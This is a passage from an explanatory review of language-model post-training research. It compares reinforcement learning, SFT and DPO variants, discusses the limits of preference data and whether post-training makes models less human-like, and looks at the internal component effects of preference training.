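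| Right product ranked first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Confident and wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Right when confident | 17% | 23% | 47% |
| Right when uncertain | 11% | 18% | 10% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the published shares. An assistant counts as confident when its scores for the 15 products are more concentrated than in the median conversation.)

The gain from reinforcement learning is about three times its standard error. The gain from SFT is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The last two rows also favor reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model was right almost half the time when it was confident and about a tenth of the time when it was uncertain. SFT made the model less confident without making its confidence a much better guide to whether it was right.

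We can calculate from the published reward that training moved the right product from an average of about eleventh out of 15 to only about eighth, which is where random ranking would put it. The trained models put the right product first far more often than chance, so they had learned something, but a good part of the improvement probably came from no longer ranking it at the bottom of the list.

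The models also did not clearly learn to question users better. The original model became much more certain during a conversation. The version trained by reinforcement learning gained about half as much certainty, and the SFT version hardly any. Some of the original model's certainty was misplaced, so losing it was partly an improvement, but we would expect a model that had learned to ask good questions to get more information from its conversations.

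On the five products that people had also tried to identify, the reinforcement-learning version succeeded 27.5 percent of the time, the SFT version 22.5 percent, and the original model 26.6 percent. People succeeded 48 percent of the time. Those conversations began with a concrete request, so the improvement on vague requests may not have carried over even to clearer requests about shopping, though five products are too few to be sure. Dai and colleagues point out that they trained one small model on one kind of task, and that larger models or other tasks might give different results.

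Training seems to work better when the user has already stated the preference. Zhao, Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on PrefEval examples significantly improved a model's score. A model might simply learn from such examples that an earlier preference is likely to matter, and their one-sentence reminder gives it the same information. In Dai and colleagues' task, the user doesn't state the preference until the assistant asks, so until then there is nothing to remind the assistant of.

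### How much does the algorithm matter?

In the stage tables, the data, the rewards and the training algorithm all change together. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, isolated the algorithm by using shared code for about 240 training runs. In most of them, Li started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The preference pairs came from models' own attempts at such problems. The study therefore measures how well preference methods teach mathematics, and is only indirect evidence of how well they teach a model to suit its users.

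Li ranks the choices by how many percentage points they moved the GSM8K score:

| Choice | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 50 points |
| Type of training | 10 points |
| Learning from new responses or from a fixed set | 9 points |
| Loss function | 1 point |

The loss function is the formula that turns each training example into a number for the model to reduce. For DPO, with a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, it is

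loss = −log σ(*β*[log(*π*(*w*)/*π*₀(*w*)) − log(*π*(*l*)/*π*₀(*l*))])

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives a response, *π*₀ is the probability before training, and *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63 when *β* is 0.1. Researchers have proposed many variants that use a different curve or leave out the comparison with the original model. Most of them still learn from the same pairs, so it isn't surprising that they often end in similar places.

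Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 versions of DPO, including the standard one. None of the 19 variants did significantly better than standard DPO, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But the study could have missed moderate gains. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above standard DPO (*p* = 0.013), a difference that would be significant in a single comparison but was not after Li corrected for making 19 comparisons.

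The estimate of 1 point also doesn't hold at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, scoring 85.8 percent, compared with 83.9 for standard DPO and 80.2 for KTO, another preference method. A developer who chose a loss function by testing it on a small model could choose the wrong one for a large model.

The 50 points attributed to size need even more qualification, because the four starting models also differ in their pretraining and in Alibaba's own post-training. GSM8K's strict marking also penalizes correct answers in the wrong format. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 10.7 percent under strict marking and 62.9 percent under lenient marking, so much of its apparent weakness at mathematics came from formatting its answers incorrectly.

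The most useful result for preference alignment may be that the training had narrow effects. Five algorithms differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH test and 0.47 on three general tests. If preference training is equally narrow in other subjects, training on what raters like in one kind of request may do little for another. Li used the same training data throughout, so the study can't show how much the choice of preference pairs matters. Murthy and colleagues varied the pairs and found that different preference datasets moved a model towards either informativeness or kindness.

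### What can preference data teach?

Preference pairs record which response won but not by how much, the same weakness that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi found in rankings. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to score the two responses in each pair and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. The reward model then learned from comparisons within those pairs, so a clear win and an overwhelming one apparently counted the same. Dropping the near-ties removed noise, but also the cases in which users would have been happy with either answer.

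Absolute scores can make up for much of this loss. In Qwen3's last stage, a model gave some answers such scores by comparing them with a reference answer. That method suits questions with one good answer, but a reference written for the trainee doctor from the first section would be the wrong standard for judging an answer to the frightened patient.

Training on preference pairs also can't teach a model a behavior that neither response displays. Each of DeepSeek's pairs consisted of a user query and two candidate answers. If neither candidate asks a question before answering, no vote can reward the model for doing so. This may be one reason models that win votes on single answers still do badly when they have to find out what a user wants. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding the outcome of a whole conversation, and that reward is a kind of absolute score.

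### Do assistants become less like people?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of its kind, found that models become less like humans after post-training, although we might expect training on human preferences to have the opposite effect. The researchers collected records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. For each response, they calculated the probability that each base model and its post-trained version assigned to the choice the person actually made.

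Almost every post-trained model predicted people's choices less well than its base model. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but consistent across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The single most likely answer from a post-trained model also matched people's choices less often. Binz and colleagues therefore concluded that the drop doesn't happen only because assistants answer too predictably to match the variety in human choices.

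In the Qwen family, instruction training made Qwen2 worse at predicting people by 0.02 standard deviations and Qwen3.5 worse by 0.16. Base models improved at predicting people over the same period, so this gap would have grown even if the assistants' scores had stayed the same. The larger gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that newer assistants are less like people than older ones.

None of this is evidence that post-training makes models worse for users. The effect was largest in experiments on language processing and reasoning, where people make characteristic mistakes, and someone who asks for help with a logic puzzle doesn't want the assistant to reproduce those mistakes.

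The finding could still matter indirectly, because many user simulators are post-trained models. If post-training makes models less accurate imitators of people, a developer's assistant may become less suitable for simulating customers as it improves. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were overly polite and forthcoming, which fits this pattern.

Post-training moved models away from human behavior when developers trained them to be assistants, but closer to it when researchers trained them to imitate people. Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people better than its starting model even on tasks it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations.

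### What changes inside the model?

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, tried to see how preference training works by switching off small parts of a model. A language model computes each word by passing a list of numbers, its hidden state, through many components, and each component adds something to the list. The researchers score how strongly the model favors a preferred behavior over an alternative, set one component's contribution to zero, and calculate the score again:

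effect of a component = score with the component − score without it

Suppose a model's score for answering politely is 0.5. If removing one component lowers the score to 0.2, that component has an effect of +0.3 and supports politeness. If removing another raises the score to 0.9, that component has an effect of −0.4 and works against politeness. Both can be active in the same answer. In some of the cases studied, changing a single component reversed the outcome.

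Training with DPO changed these effects substantially and could weaken the components that worked against the preferred behavior, but it didn't always remove them. A model that has learned to behave as raters like may therefore still contain much of what made it behave differently before. That might help explain why a short reminder or a little further training can change an assistant's manner so much, although the researchers didn't test this.

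Researchers have also trained small adjustments to a model's hidden states while leaving its weights unchanged. These adjustments had between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters and achieved results comparable to DPO's on three tasks. The comparison is loose because the DPO models had different training data and computing budgets. Still, if such a small change is enough, the model must already have been able to produce the behavior.

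The three tasks were relying on supplied text rather than memorized facts, writing with a chosen sentiment, and summarizing posts. These are simpler than working out what an individual user wants, and most of the models, including GPT-2, were old. All the models had some fine-tuning before the experiment, so the behaviors that DPO brought out may not have come from pretraining.

### What the base model supplies

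Reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes works in the same way, by making a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 55.0 to 67.6 percent, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90 percent. Imitating a larger model raised that share to 93.3 percent, a difference of only one problem on the 30-problem test.

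The base model may even supply some of an assistant's manner. DeepSeek pretrained the base model behind R1 only on web pages and e-books, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model was therefore probably trained on some assistant-style writing before post-training began, which may partly explain why a few thousand examples helped Dev1 so much.

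Comparing R1-Zero with R1 shows that post-training can cause a very large difference in aggregate preference between models with the same base and similar mathematical ability, at least as LLM judges measure it. Dai and colleagues' experiment shows a smaller causal effect on how well a model learns what one user wants. Neither result shows how much of R1's final score, or of Qwen3.5-9B's remaining shortfall, depends on the base model. To find out, researchers would have to give several base models the same post-training and ask people which resulting assistants they prefer.
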